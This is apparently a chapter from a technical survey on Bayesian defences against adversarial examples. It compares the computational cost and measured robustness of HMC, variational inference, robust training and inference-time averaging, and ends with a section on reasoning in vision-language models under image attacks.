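Mean-field variational inference, the independent-Gaussian method used earlier for the robust posterior, is one of the approximations that need the least computation. It stores twice as many numbers as an ordinary network. An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points. SGLD trains one network with added noise and saves copies of its weights during training.

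Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is much more accurate and much slower. It treats θ as the position of a ball on a surface whose height is −log p(θ|D), so good settings lie in the valleys. The program gives the ball a random momentum m, follows its path in many short steps, and computes the total energy at both ends:

$$H(\theta, m) = -\log p(\theta \mid D) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2, \qquad P(\text{accept}) = \min\big(1,\, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}}\big)$$

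If the path were computed perfectly, H would stay constant and the program would always accept the end point as its next draw. Real steps have some error, which the acceptance rule corrects. In the full-batch version, each step needs the gradient over the whole training set, so it takes as much computation as an epoch of ordinary training.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on modern networks and compared the computation it needed for training on CIFAR-10 with that of less computationally demanding methods. In the table, S is the number of parameter settings the developer chooses to average over.

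| Method | Training epochs | Relative to ordinary training | Numbers stored per parameter | Passes per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 800 | 1.6 | 2 | S |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 25,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| SGLD | 50,000 | 100 | S | S |
| HMC | about 50 million | 100,000 | S | S |

If ordinary training took an hour, HMC would take more than 11 years on the same hardware. Izmailov's group used 512 TPUs, Google's processors for machine learning, compared with 8 for the other methods. With perfect scaling, 64 times as many processors would reduce the 11 years to about nine weeks. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit for HMC at a few hundred thousand parameters. The record-holding robust network for CIFAR-10 has hundreds of times as many.

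Memory is a smaller problem. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million parameters, or 45 megabytes at four bytes each. Mean-field inference stores a mean and a spread for each parameter, which takes 90 megabytes, and can draw any number of settings from them. Storing a hundred settings from SGLD or HMC takes 4.5 gigabytes.

The extra work of a Bayesian treatment can improve accuracy on ordinary data. Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian networks sampled with HMC did significantly better than standard training and ensembles, but performed poorly when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. Since an attack changes the distribution of inputs, a more accurate posterior might not make a classifier more robust.

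### Parameter draws multiply with attacks

Robust Bayesian training has to sample both the parameters and the attacks. To estimate the gradient of the exact variational objective, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* draws S settings of θ at each training step and simulates K attacks on every image for each setting. If each attack takes T gradient steps, an image needs S × K × T attack steps and S × K training passes. With the earlier estimates of two units of arithmetic for an attack step and three for a training step, the total is

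$$\text{work per image} = S \times K \times (2T + 3)$$

| Training | S | K | T | Work per image | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | none | none | 3 | 1 |
| Robust, one draw of each | 1 | 1 | 10 | 23 | 7.7 |
| Robust, several settings | 5 | 1 | 10 | 115 | 38 |
| Robust, several settings and attacks | 5 | 4 | 10 | 460 | 153 |

A developer can avoid most of this computation. The simpler objective based on Jensen's inequality needs only one draw of each kind, although its gradient estimates are noisier. If the only randomness is Gaussian noise added after the attack, all K attacks on an image can also share the same gradient steps, which reduces the last row from 460 units to 5 × (20 + 4 × 3) = 160. Attacks with random starting points or random step sizes can't share steps in this way.

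After training, the system no longer simulates attacks, so K and T drop out of the calculation, but S remains because the prediction is still an average over θ.

The number of parameter settings, S, can differ between training and queries. A program can train with one new setting per step and still average over 100 settings per query, the number Feng and colleagues used in their tests. Each query then takes 100 passes, as many as a quick prediction with 100 noisy copies in randomised smoothing. Using only the mean of each parameter takes one pass but gives up the averaging.

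There is also a mismatch between the simulated attacks and the deployed system. Each attack in training targets one setting of θ, while a real attacker has to fool the average of many. This should make training slightly too cautious, because

$$\max_{x'} \Big[-\log \mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(y \mid x', \theta)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\theta \Big[\max_{x'}\, -\log p(y \mid x', \theta)\Big]$$

The left side is the worst loss an attacker can cause with one image shown to all the networks. The right side is the worst loss when the attacker can choose a different image for each network, so it is at least as large. The inequality assumes that training finds the worst attack each time, which PGD may not do.

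### What the defender has to know about the attacker

The attack model p(x'|x) summarises several judgements about attackers the defender has probably never met. Rios Insua and colleagues divide these into judgements about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Each enters the simulated attacks at a different point and can be wrong in a different way.

| Judgement | Where it enters the simulation | Example of a costly mistake |
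|---|---|---|
| Goals | The attacker's utility for each outcome | The attacker wants honest mail blocked so that people stop using the filter |
| Knowledge | The attacker's estimate of how the classifier will respond | The attacker has a copy of the filter and tests messages on it |
| Capabilities | The set of changes the attacker can make | The attacker changes six features, but the model allows only one |

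The malware sampler, for example, assumes that nobody alters harmless files, so it would misrepresent an attacker with the goal in the first row. Rios Insua's group also describe attackers who change the structure of the problem instead of individual inputs. A spammer who sends ten times as much spam makes every suspicious message more likely to be spam without altering any message. An attack model of the form p(x'|x) can't represent this, so the defender has to adjust the label frequencies separately.

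The attacker's knowledge is especially hard to judge. Rios Insua and colleagues think that attackers, except perhaps insiders, almost never know the system perfectly, and that partial knowledge is the most common case in security. But partial knowledge is harder to model, because the defender must decide which parts the attacker knows and what the attacker guesses about the rest.

### A regress of beliefs

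Predicting an attack leads to a regress. The defender needs to know how the attacker expects the classifier to respond, which depends on whether the attacker expects it to be protected. That depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on.

Spam filtering illustrates the first few levels of strategic reasoning, and no strategy at these levels is best against every opponent. A simple filter is designed without considering attackers, so spammers add innocuous words to their messages. A defender who anticipates this treats those words as signs of spam. Spammers who anticipate that response use other words, or send the message unaltered because the filter now targets disguised messages.

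The defender has to stop reasoning about the attacker's reasoning at some level. Gallego Alcalá uses level-k thinking for the related problem of a program that learns by acting against opponents. A level-0 player has no model of its opponent, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, and so on. Dalvi's group stopped after the defender's reply to the first attack. A defender can also put probabilities on several levels, such as assuming that 70% of attackers expect an unprotected filter and 30% expect a protected one. At the last level, the defender has no information and can use a broad distribution over the attacker's beliefs instead of reasoning further.

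The amount of computation required is a reason to stop early when modelling how attacker and defender anticipate each other. With the earlier malware figures, one protected answer might require 300,000 simulated files, each with an attack that needs 3,080 classifier evaluations, or up to about 920 million evaluations in total. An attacker who expected this protection would have to compute a protected answer for each of the 77 versions of a file. A defender who simulated 300,000 such attackers would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ evaluations to classify one file.

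Adversarial training ends the regress by assuming that the attacker can see θ and so doesn't need beliefs about the classifier. The training program generates new attacks whenever θ changes. This makes the problem much easier to compute, but it prepares the classifier for an attacker who usually knows more than real attackers do.

### When the attack model is wrong

An error in the attack model matters if it changes a decision. In the earlier spam example, one email in 10,000 is a friendly message with a 20% chance of being spam, and two are advertisements with a 90% chance. If attackers turn a share s of the advertisements into copies of the friendly message, and the change itself reveals nothing about the label, the probability that such a message is spam is

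$$p(\text{spam} \mid x') = \frac{0.2 + 1.8s}{1 + 2s}$$

The probability that the message is spam exceeds one half when s, the share of advertisements that attackers alter, is above 0.375. A defender who assumes s = 0.5 therefore blocks the message, as would one who knows that the true value is 0.9. But if attackers alter a tenth of the advertisements, the probability is 32% and the filter should deliver the message. Out of ten million emails, a filter that still assumed s = 0.5 would block 820 legitimate messages to stop 380 pieces of spam.

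Giving zero probability to a change that attackers really make is more dangerous than estimating its probability poorly, because Bayes' rule then gives the true original no weight, however well it would explain x'. More draws can't correct this. The defender can reserve a small probability for changes outside the main model, but in high dimensions it is spread over so many possible changes that each gets almost none.

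A Bayesian model also needs an assumption about the share of inputs that attackers alter. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* includes two Bayesian networks, one trained only on attacked digits and the other on equal numbers of clean and attacked digits, both with the same random one-step attack. The first was 84% accurate on clean digits and 58% accurate under 50-step PGD with an L2 budget of 2, while the second was 96% and 67% accurate. The first network did worse even when every test digit was attacked, as its training assumed. A wrong assumption about the share can't explain this, so clean examples probably also make the network easier to train.

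### Worst-case training has an attacker too

Bayesian statisticians can argue that defenders who use adversarial training also have to specify an attacker, and that they do so with complete certainty. A defender who chooses an L-infinity budget of eight levels has made a strong claim about the attacker's capabilities, even without writing down a probability. This argument is a reply to the common objection that nobody can specify an attacker in as much detail as a Bayesian defence requires.

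Worst-case robustness depends on the budget ε, but within that budget the defender doesn't have to model the attacker's goals or beliefs. A classifier that withstands the most damaging change of size at most ε also withstands every other change within the budget, whatever the attacker wants or knows. Good average performance over a distribution of attacks doesn't give the same guarantee, because the classifier can still fail completely against one of them.

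The worst case can be a poor guide to choosing a classifier if attacks are rare. For example, one classifier might be 96% accurate on clean images and 60% accurate under attack, while another is 90% and 74% accurate. A defender who looks only at the worst case picks the second. But if 5% of images are attacked, the first is 94.2% accurate overall and the second 89.2%. The first remains better as long as fewer than 30% of images are attacked. However, a fixed estimate of how often attacks occur leaves out how attackers may respond to the choice. If they notice that the first classifier is easier to fool and alter 80% of the images, its accuracy drops to 67.2%, ten percentage points below the second's.

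### Two distributions that don't fit together

Writing an attacker and a defender in the language of probability doesn't guarantee that they form a valid probability model. In Bayesian Adversarial Learning, which Ye and Zhu proposed in 2018, a program alternates between drawing parameters θ and drawing an attacked training set D'. The two distributions are

$$p(\theta \mid D') \propto p(\theta)\, e^{-L(D', \theta)}, \qquad p(D' \mid \theta, D) \propto e^{\,L(D', \theta) - \alpha\, c(D', D)}$$

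The learner prefers parameters with a low loss L on the attacked data, while the attacker prefers data with a high loss after subtracting a penalty c for changing the original data D. The value of α sets how much this penalty matters.

This procedure, called Gibbs sampling, is a standard way to draw from a joint distribution of two unknowns. It works if both conditional distributions come from the same joint distribution, but Arce and colleagues prove that the two used here do not.

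A small case with two parameter settings and two attacked data sets shows the conflict. The loss is 0 when the setting and data set match and 1 when they don't, all changes carry the same penalty, and the prior is equal. Given either data set, the learner picks the matching setting with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Given either setting, the attacker picks the data set that doesn't match with the same probability. No joint distribution can satisfy both rules, because the setting and data set would have to match 73% of the time under the learner's rule and 27% of the time under the attacker's.

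In general, any joint distribution that gives the learner's rule must have the form p(θ) e^(−L(D',θ)) g(D'), where g does not depend on θ. For this distribution to give the attacker's rule as well, g would have to be proportional to e^(2L(D',θ) − αc(D',D)), which depends on θ through the loss. No joint distribution can therefore give both rules, unless the loss is the sum of a term that depends only on the data and a term that depends only on the parameters. In that case, the attacker's changes would not affect which parameters fit best, so no defence would be needed.

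The program still runs, but its result depends on when someone stops it. In the small case, its draws match 73% of the time right after the learner's turn and 27% right after the attacker's. Arce's group describe their criticism as formal and make no claim about how useful the algorithm is in practice. The algorithm may well produce a robust classifier, but the spread of its parameter draws isn't posterior uncertainty, so a defender has no theoretical reason to trust that spread when deciding whether to withhold an answer.

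### Are Bayesian networks robust without a defence?

If averaging over θ already protected a network, the developer could skip the simulated attacks. There is some theory behind this hope. Different parameter settings can respond to a small change in an image in different ways, and their gradients may cancel out in the average, which leaves a gradient attack without a direction to follow. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, and a related paper from 2020 reported experiments that seemed to confirm it. Feng and colleagues examined the public code, corrected several errors and repeated the attacks on MNIST:

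| Posterior and attack | Accuracy reported earlier | Accuracy after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Mean-field, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Mean-field, PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

One error was that the networks' scores were so large that the computer rounded many gradients to exactly zero. An attack that follows the sign of a zero gradient doesn't change the image, so the test counted unchanged digits as having survived an attack. The code also applied the softmax twice. With two labels, a second softmax turns probabilities of 1 and 0 into 0.73 and 0.27, so the loss can vary only between 0.31 and 1.31, which leaves the attack much less room to increase the loss.

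The attacks also averaged the networks' gradients instead of computing the gradient for their average prediction. Suppose one network gives the true label a probability of 0.9, while another has been fooled and gives it 0.01. If changes to the image affect both networks' scores for the true label equally strongly, about 91% of the size of the averaged gradient comes from the fooled network, where further changes gain nothing, whereas about 90% of the gradient for the average prediction comes from the network that is still right.

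Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with HMC and three approximations that need less computation, and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD. Each step used 10 posterior draws, so the attack took 400 gradient computations per image, ten times as many as for an ordinary network. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the HMC network was 0.6% accurate, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary network of the same design. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of eight levels, the approximations scored between 4.2% and 5.3%, and the ordinary network 4.7%. There was no significant difference at smaller budgets either.

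A Bayesian neural network might still detect an attack even if it can't find the right label. Its posterior draws may give different predictions for an attacked image, in which case the system could withhold an answer. To test this, Feng's group attacked images with PGD+, which first tries to induce a wrong label and then lowers the network's uncertainty about it. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and measured accuracy as they discarded more of the most uncertain ones. Averaged over all discard rates, accuracy would be 87.5% for a perfect detector, 50% for random discarding and 12.5% for a detector that always discarded the clean images first.

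On CIFAR-10, the three Bayesian methods scored about 20%, so they mostly discarded clean images and kept attacked ones. HMC did better than the approximations on the smaller data sets, scoring 60% on MNIST and 41% on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The MNIST score is better than random discarding would achieve, so an accurate posterior seems to keep a slight ability to detect attacks on easy images, but far too little to rely on.

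Feng's group argue that the theory, which concerns the limit of infinite data, doesn't explain the earlier results on finite data sets, though they don't dispute the theory itself. Their HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, so they leave open whether HMC would make a large network robust. Even if it did, few developers could use it, because it takes 100,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

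### Certificates for an average of networks

Since the posterior alone offers no protection, researchers have tried to combine Bayesian networks with robust training. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues proposed certified training for these networks in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021). A certificate for an average of networks can use the same interval bounds as one for a single network. For each draw of θ, a program computes the lowest probability that the network could assign to the true label under any attack within the budget. The average of these minimums is a lower bound on the average prediction for that label, because one attacked image can't do more damage than a separate worst image for each draw.

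If three sampled networks give the label probabilities of at least 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 under attack, their average is at least 0.57. The attack therefore can't change the label predicted by the average, although it might change the third network's own prediction. The interval calculation takes about two passes per network, so 100 sampled networks need about 200 passes per image, both to certify a prediction and in any training step that uses all 100 networks.

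Feng and colleagues object that this and several other attempts at Bayesian adversarial training change the variational objective in ways that depart from Bayesian inference, and that these papers test only accuracy, not whether the networks' uncertainty estimates stay reliable under attack. A worst-case likelihood has the same flaw as simulated attacks that use the true label, because the values it gives to the possible labels need not add up to 1.

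Generalised Bayesian inference accepts this openly. It multiplies the prior by e^(−loss) for any sensible loss, whether or not the result is a likelihood. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) takes this route and defines a robust posterior from the loss under attack. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, the worst attack within an L2 budget δ has an exact formula:

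$$\max_{\lVert u \rVert \le \delta} \big(y - \theta^\top (x + u)\big)^2 = \big(\,|y - \theta^\top x| + \delta \lVert \theta \rVert\,\big)^2$$

If the clean error is 1, the length of θ is 2 and δ is 0.1, the squared error rises from 1 to 1.44. Training does not require PGD or any other simulated attack. The paper's guarantees cover new data, with or without an attack, and still provide a bound if the attacker's budget differs from the one used in training. However, the formula requires a linear model. For a neural network that classifies images, the developer has to search for the worst attack or use interval bounds that may be too wide.

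## When is each approach worth its cost, and can they share the work?

In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce and colleagues timed both training and queries. The table compares the slowest training-time defence, which trains on a mixture of random attacks, with the slowest inference-time defence, the online weighted estimator with 100 stored inputs and five posterior draws.

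| Task | One training batch: ordinary, robust | One query: ordinary, averaged over origins |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 2.48 ms, 4.69 ms | 1.60 ms, 2,470 ms |
| Wine quality | 0.75 ms, 0.70 ms | 0.63 ms, 3.39 ms |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.74 ms, 0.66 ms | 0.65 ms, 3.47 ms |
| California house prices | 0.74 ms, 0.68 ms | 0.62 ms, 3.44 ms |

The last three tasks predict a number instead of a label. Robust training appears slightly faster than ordinary training on these tasks, perhaps because Arce and colleagues spent less effort optimising the ordinary code.

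### How many queries repay robust training

Averaging adds about 2,468 milliseconds to each MNIST query, and robust training adds 2.21 milliseconds to each training batch. Protecting one digit by averaging therefore takes as much extra time as about 1,100 batches of robust training. If a training run has 10,000 batches, robust training adds 22 seconds, which is about the time averaging adds over nine queries, so robust training takes less extra time if the classifier will handle more digits than that.

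The figure of nine depends on several assumptions, which the next table changes one or two at a time.

| Assumption | Digits needed to repay robust training |
|---|---|
| As measured, 10,000 batches | 9 |
| As measured, 100,000 batches | 90 |
| Training with ten-step PGD, at 7.7 times the ordinary time | 67 |
| Averaging adds only 12 ms per digit | 1,800 |
| Ten-step PGD, and averaging adds only 12 ms | 14,000 |

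The 12 milliseconds are a guess at what better software could achieve. The estimator computes 500 weights per query, each taking 4.9 milliseconds for digits and 0.006 for wines. That is a 900-fold difference, although a digit has only 71 times as many features as a wine. The convolutional network used for digits accounts for some of the gap, but 4.9 milliseconds is twice as long as an ordinary training batch takes. A program that attacked all 100 stored digits in parallel would do roughly the work of one training batch per posterior draw, so five draws would take about 12 milliseconds. Some of the slowdown on MNIST therefore probably comes from the implementation rather than the number of features.

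Faster software would not keep the method competitive, because 100 stored digits are too few for an accurate average. Using all 60,000 training digits would raise the time per query from 12 milliseconds to about seven seconds, and robust training would again take less total time after a handful of queries.

For wines, averaging adds 2.76 milliseconds per query. If robust training doubled the time per batch, 10,000 batches would take an extra 7.5 seconds, about as much time as averaging adds over 2,700 wines. A laboratory that tests a few hundred wines a year would therefore use less computation by averaging, but it would save only a few seconds of processor time, so it should choose the defence that predicts better.

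### Accuracy under attack

Arce and colleagues attacked the MNIST classifiers with an L2 budget of 2. The table includes the negative log-likelihood. Lower is better, and a uniform guess over the ten digits scores 2.3.

| Defence | Accuracy: clean, 50-step PGD | Negative log-likelihood: clean, 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96%, 6% | 0.12, 16.33 |
| Adversarial training with a fixed one-step attack | 87%, 14% | 2.82, 14.90 |
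| Training with a one-step attack plus random noise | 96%, 67% | 0.37, 3.56 |
| Training with a mixture of random attacks | 97%, 70% | 0.22, 2.88 |
| Training against a second network that learns to attack | 96%, 60% | 0.38, 4.64 |
| Online averaging at inference time | 89%, 81% | 3.46, 4.10 |

Online averaging was 11 points more accurate than the best training-time defence under PGD, but eight points less accurate on clean digits. If these figures held in use, attackers would have to alter more than 42% of the digits for averaging to make fewer mistakes overall. Few classifiers face that many attacks, though a fraud detector that checks only suspicious cases might.

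The ranking also depends on the attack. PGD+ uses half of its 50 steps to cause a wrong label and the other half to raise the network's uncertainty. Under this attack, mixed training reached 87% and online averaging 84%.

Mixed training gave better probabilities than averaging, whether or not there was an attack. On clean digits, mixed training scored 0.22 and averaging scored 3.46. Under PGD, every method scored worse than a uniform guess, so a defender who needs probabilities because some errors are worse than others couldn't rely on any of them. Under PGD+, mixed training scored a useful 0.91, while online averaging scored 3.68.

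Arce and colleagues also tested the uncertainty estimates by mixing digits with clothing images from FashionMNIST, which a digit classifier should reject. They altered the digits to make the network wrong and unsure, and the clothing to make it confident. The system then discarded the half of the images it was most uncertain about. On the remaining images, mixed training and training against a learned attacker gave higher accuracy than either averaging method at every attack strength.

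### Random attacks against a fixed one

Two rows of the table isolate the effect of randomness in training. Plain adversarial training and the one-step attack with noise each train on equal numbers of clean and attacked digits. Adding the noise raises accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67% and clean accuracy from 87% to 96%. Arce and colleagues attribute both gains to the probabilistic model of the attacker.

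Their result may come mainly from repairing a weakness of one-step attacks, rather than from the defender's uncertainty about the attacker. One-step training is known to be fragile, and Wong, Rice and Kolter had already found that a random change before the attack step made it competitive with PGD training. Gaussian noise after the step may help for a similar reason, by preventing the network from adapting to one predictable point per image. The experiment does not include a network trained on ordinary multi-step PGD, which would help to separate the two explanations.

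The plain adversarial training baseline is weak in other respects too. It was only 44% accurate under a single-step attack, the kind it had trained on, compared with 32% for the undefended network. If it had merely overfitted to single-step attacks, it would have resisted this one well and failed under PGD. It labelled 87% of clean digits correctly, but its log-likelihood on them was worse than that of a uniform guess, so its errors must have been very confident. Under an attack that only tries to raise uncertainty, it was 79% accurate, compared with 89% for the undefended network. Better tuning or a stronger training attack would probably have improved all of these figures, so the 14% is weak evidence of how well adversarial training can do.

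The comparison may also understate how well mixed training works. Its simulated attacks had an L2 budget of 1, half the budget used in the test. A defender who expected a budget of 2 could have trained for it, though this would perhaps have lowered clean accuracy.

### An attack on the average itself

A training-time defence adds no steps at inference time, so an attack on the network targets the whole system. With online averaging, the attacker has to fool both the network and the weighting. The paper describes several attacks that follow the network's loss, but none designed to exploit the weighting. Its 81% could therefore drop under an adaptive attack, as the early results for diffusion purification did.

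The weighting looks easy to exploit. Under one posterior draw, let c_i be stored digit i after the simulated one-step attack, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in the attack model. The weights of two stored digits compare as follows:

$$\log \frac{w_i}{w_k} = \frac{\lVert x' - c_k \rVert^2 - \lVert x' - c_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The digit whose attacked copy is closer to x' gets more weight. Suppose the closest copy comes from a 2 and is 8 away from x', the closest copy of a 7 is 9 away, and the two copies are 10 apart. The attacker only needs to move the image past the plane halfway between the two copies, which is (9² − 8²)/(2 × 10) = 0.85 away, well within a budget of 2.

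These distances are invented, and the real system averages over 100 stored digits and five draws. But the formula is smooth, so an attacker who knows the stored digits can compute its gradient and run PGD on the complete system. Drawing a new random subset of stored digits for each query would make the attack harder, because the attacker would need a change that works for most subsets. Until someone runs such an attack, the 11-point advantage of averaging is an upper estimate.

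### Is averaging better where it is fast?

With 11 chemical measurements per wine, averaging takes only five times as long as an ordinary query. The next table shows the typical prediction error (root mean squared error) on clean inputs, under 50-step PGD, and under PGD+.

| Data set | No defence | Mixed training | Training against a learned attacker | Online averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.75, 15.19, 22.47 | 0.74, 1.09, 1.53 | 0.79, 0.90, 0.96 | 1.11, 1.11, 1.08 |
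| Energy use | 2.32, 8.55, 9.73 | 2.27, 2.93, 4.69 | 2.25, 3.71, 5.91 | 2.96, 3.19, 3.17 |
| House prices | 0.20, 0.43, 0.76 | 0.23, 0.52, 0.63 | 0.33, 0.41, 0.46 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.45 |

On wines, training against a learned attacker beats averaging in every column. Averaging keeps the error almost constant under attack, but so would a program that ignored its input and always predicted the average quality. That program's error would be about 0.9, the standard deviation of the quality scores, or 1 if the scores had been standardised first. Averaging had a higher error than this program even on clean wines.

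Averaging did best on energy use, where its error under PGD+ was 3.17, compared with 4.69 for mixed training, although its error on clean inputs was larger. For house prices, averaging was no better under PGD than no defence at all, so computing an average quickly doesn't guarantee that it will be a good one. All these results use only 100 stored inputs, and a larger sample might improve them with little extra computation in such small problems.

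### Spam filters and short lists of origins

Inference-time protection has worked better on spam. Rios Insua and colleagues tested it on Spambase emails with a naive Bayes filter and an attacker who could insert one good word into each spam message. The filter uses a 2018 method from Naveiro's group, which computes the probability of receiving the observed email under each label.

| Filter and mail | Accuracy | Honest mail blocked | Spam delivered |
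|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, clean mail | 88.6% | 6.8% | 19% |
| Unprotected, attacked mail | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50% |
| Protected, attacked mail | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |

The paper gives 0.680 as the share of legitimate email that the unprotected filter blocks. This must be a misprint for 0.068, because about 39% of the emails are spam, and a filter that blocked 68% of the rest could not be 88.6% accurate.

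The protected filter is more accurate on attacked mail than the unprotected one is on clean mail. Rios Insua and colleagues suggest that taking the attacker into account has a regularising effect. The drop in blocked honest mail suggests a more specific cause: messages that attackers could have disguised but didn't are less likely to be spam. If 60% of the messages that look a certain way are spam and attackers disguise half of that spam, only 43% of the messages that still look this way are spam, so the protected filter delivers them.

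This advantage depends on attackers behaving in the way the filter was designed for. If spammers stopped disguising their messages, the filter would become too lenient. The attackers in the test did behave as assumed, so the 91.9% was measured under favourable conditions.

Robust training also raised the accuracy of Gallego Alcalá's two spam filters by 1.5 and 2.3 points over each filter's clean accuracy before protection. Inference-time protection raised accuracy by 3.3 points on the same measure, but it started from a less accurate filter, so these gains can't be used to rank the two approaches.

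Averaging is practical for a spam filter if the attacker may insert only one word, because each message then has few possible originals, whether the filter records 54 words or 54,000. It is similarly practical for a file scanner designed to withstand one or two changes, but not for an image classifier designed to withstand small changes to every pixel.

The choice can also depend on the type of classifier. Gallego and colleagues proposed their training-time method for differentiable classifiers. For decision trees, or for naive Bayes with binary features, considering a short list of possible original inputs at inference time may be easier than robust training.

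### Correcting for the same attack twice

A developer who combines the two protections by naively averaging over origins with a robustly trained classifier will get wrong probabilities.

In the earlier spam example, a filter trained on simulated attacks gives the friendly message x' a 0.55 probability of being spam, which already accounts for the chance that x' is a disguised advertisement. It gives an undisguised advertisement a probability of 0.9. Suppose the system now assumes that x' is equally likely to have started as either message and averages the filter's two outputs. The result is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.725, which is higher than the correct answer of 0.55 because the averaging accounts for the disguise a second time.

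Double correction does less harm when all the plausible original images have the same label, as with most small changes to clear images. Giving training and inference different jobs avoids it. In randomised smoothing, for example, training prepares the network for noise, and the vote at inference time provides the certificate.

Averaging over shifted copies of an image can also be combined with adversarial training, though most of the robustness still comes from the training. Against an attacker who knew the shifts, averaging raised the accuracy of Lao and colleagues' adversarially trained network by six points. Without averaging, that network was already about 40 points more accurate than the ordinary network that Feng's group tested under a similar attack. Averaging requires several passes through the network for every query, which may be worthwhile for a classifier that receives few queries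 or whose owner can't repeat the training.

### Adding a small part to a finished classifier

Many users of a classifier can't retrain it at all, because the owner won't release the training data or because the computation is out of reach. Wang and Diao (2023), in *Post-train Black-box Defense via Bayesian Boundary Correction*, leave the finished classifier unchanged and train a small additional model on top of it. If g(x) holds the original scores and φ(x) the features that the classifier extracts from the image, the corrected scores are

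$$g_{\theta'}(x) = f_{\theta'}(\varphi(x)) + g(x)$$

Only the parameters θ′ of the small model f need training. Wang and Diao draw N settings of θ′ and average the resulting predictions. They chose this design partly because sampling a posterior over millions of parameters is slow.

The large network runs once per query, and only the small model runs N times. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and ends in 512 features. A small model with one hidden layer of 512 units and ten outputs would add about 270,000 parameters. Twenty small models and the original network would have 16 to 17 million parameters in total, compared with 220 million for twenty complete networks. The computation per query would rise by a few per cent instead of twentyfold.

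To train the small model, Wang and Diao define a joint density for a clean image x, an attacked version x' and a label y:

$$p(x, x', y) \propto \exp\big(g(x)[y] + g(x')[y] - \lambda\, d(x, x')\big)$$

Here d(x, x') is the distance between the clean image x and the attacked image x', and λ is the weight on that distance. For a given clean image, the density of an attacked version is then roughly proportional to exp(g(x')[y] − λ d(x, x')). This is an odd description of an attacker, because it assigns higher density to changes that leave the true label with a high score, and an attacker wants that score to be low. It makes more sense as a training objective, because training can raise the density of an attacked image by raising the score of its true label.

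Wang and Diao argue that many different boundaries can separate the clean data equally well, and that each resists some attacks better than others. An average over these boundaries should be harder to fool than any single one. In tests by Feng's group, averaging did not give ordinary Bayesian networks this advantage. But Wang and Diao's method also trains on attacked images, so its robustness doesn't have to come from averaging alone.

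According to Wang and Diao, the method improves robustness without a severe loss of clean accuracy, both in image classifiers and in classifiers that recognise human activities from moving skeletons. They also tested whether the robustness came only from hiding gradients from attackers. They present the method as a way to gain robustness with little extra computation, not as the strongest possible defence.

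The small model can correct only some errors because its only input is what the original network extracts from the image. If an attacked image of a 2 and a clean image of a 7 produced exactly the same features and scores, the small model could not tell them apart with any setting of θ′. If the original network loses the relevant information early on, either its lower layers need retraining or a defence has to change the image before it reaches the network.

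### More reasoning in vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a written question, and answer in text. They can use extra computation at inference time by writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer. This raises the same question of whether extra computation on each query can replace robust training, although the reasoning doesn't average over clean originals.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) takes up an earlier finding by Zaremba and colleagues that longer reasoning made a language model more resistant to many text attacks. The effect was much weaker on images, where the success rate of attacks against o1-v, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

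McDonald and colleagues proposed that extra reasoning helps more when the training data resemble the attacked images. They compared three versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The first had no robust training. For the second, FARE, developers briefly fine-tuned the image encoder, which turns an image into features, on attacks of up to two brightness levels. The third, Delta2, had training that included attacks of up to eight levels throughout.

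The test used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs altered by up to 16 levels to fool other models. Each question offered 30 possible labels. The models either answered immediately, using at most five tokens (words or parts of words), or reasoned for up to 500 tokens before answering.

| Model | Attacked images: immediate, reasoned | Clean images: immediate, reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no robust training | 38.0%, 44.5% | 69.5%, 82.0% |
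| FARE, encoder fine-tuned | 56.0%, 65.5% | 61.5%, 71.0% |
| Delta2, robust training throughout | 62.0%, 73.0% | 62.0%, 72.5% |

Robust training raised accuracy on attacked images by up to 24 points without any reasoning. Reasoning alone added 6.5 points to the unprotected model and took up to 100 times as many tokens. Since a model generates tokens one after another, the user waits much longer for the answer. Delta2 with reasoning reached 73%, compared with the 68.5% expected if the two gains added up.

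However, the evidence that the two approaches reinforce each other is weak. The extra 4.5 points amount to nine photographs. McDonald and colleagues report that only the robustly trained models gained significantly from reasoning on attacked images, but they required a p-value below 0.01. The unprotected model's gain had a p-value of 0.042, which would be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. Delta2's accuracy was almost the same on clean and attacked images, so its 11-point gain is the ordinary benefit of reasoning about an image that the attack did not impair.

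Larger models did not make up for the lack of robust training. On a harder version of the test with 1,000 labels, reasoning raised accuracy on attacked images from 27.0% to 27.5% for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and from 13.0% to 18.0% for Qwen-2.5-VL-72B. Accuracy on clean images rose more, by 5 and 10.5 points respectively.

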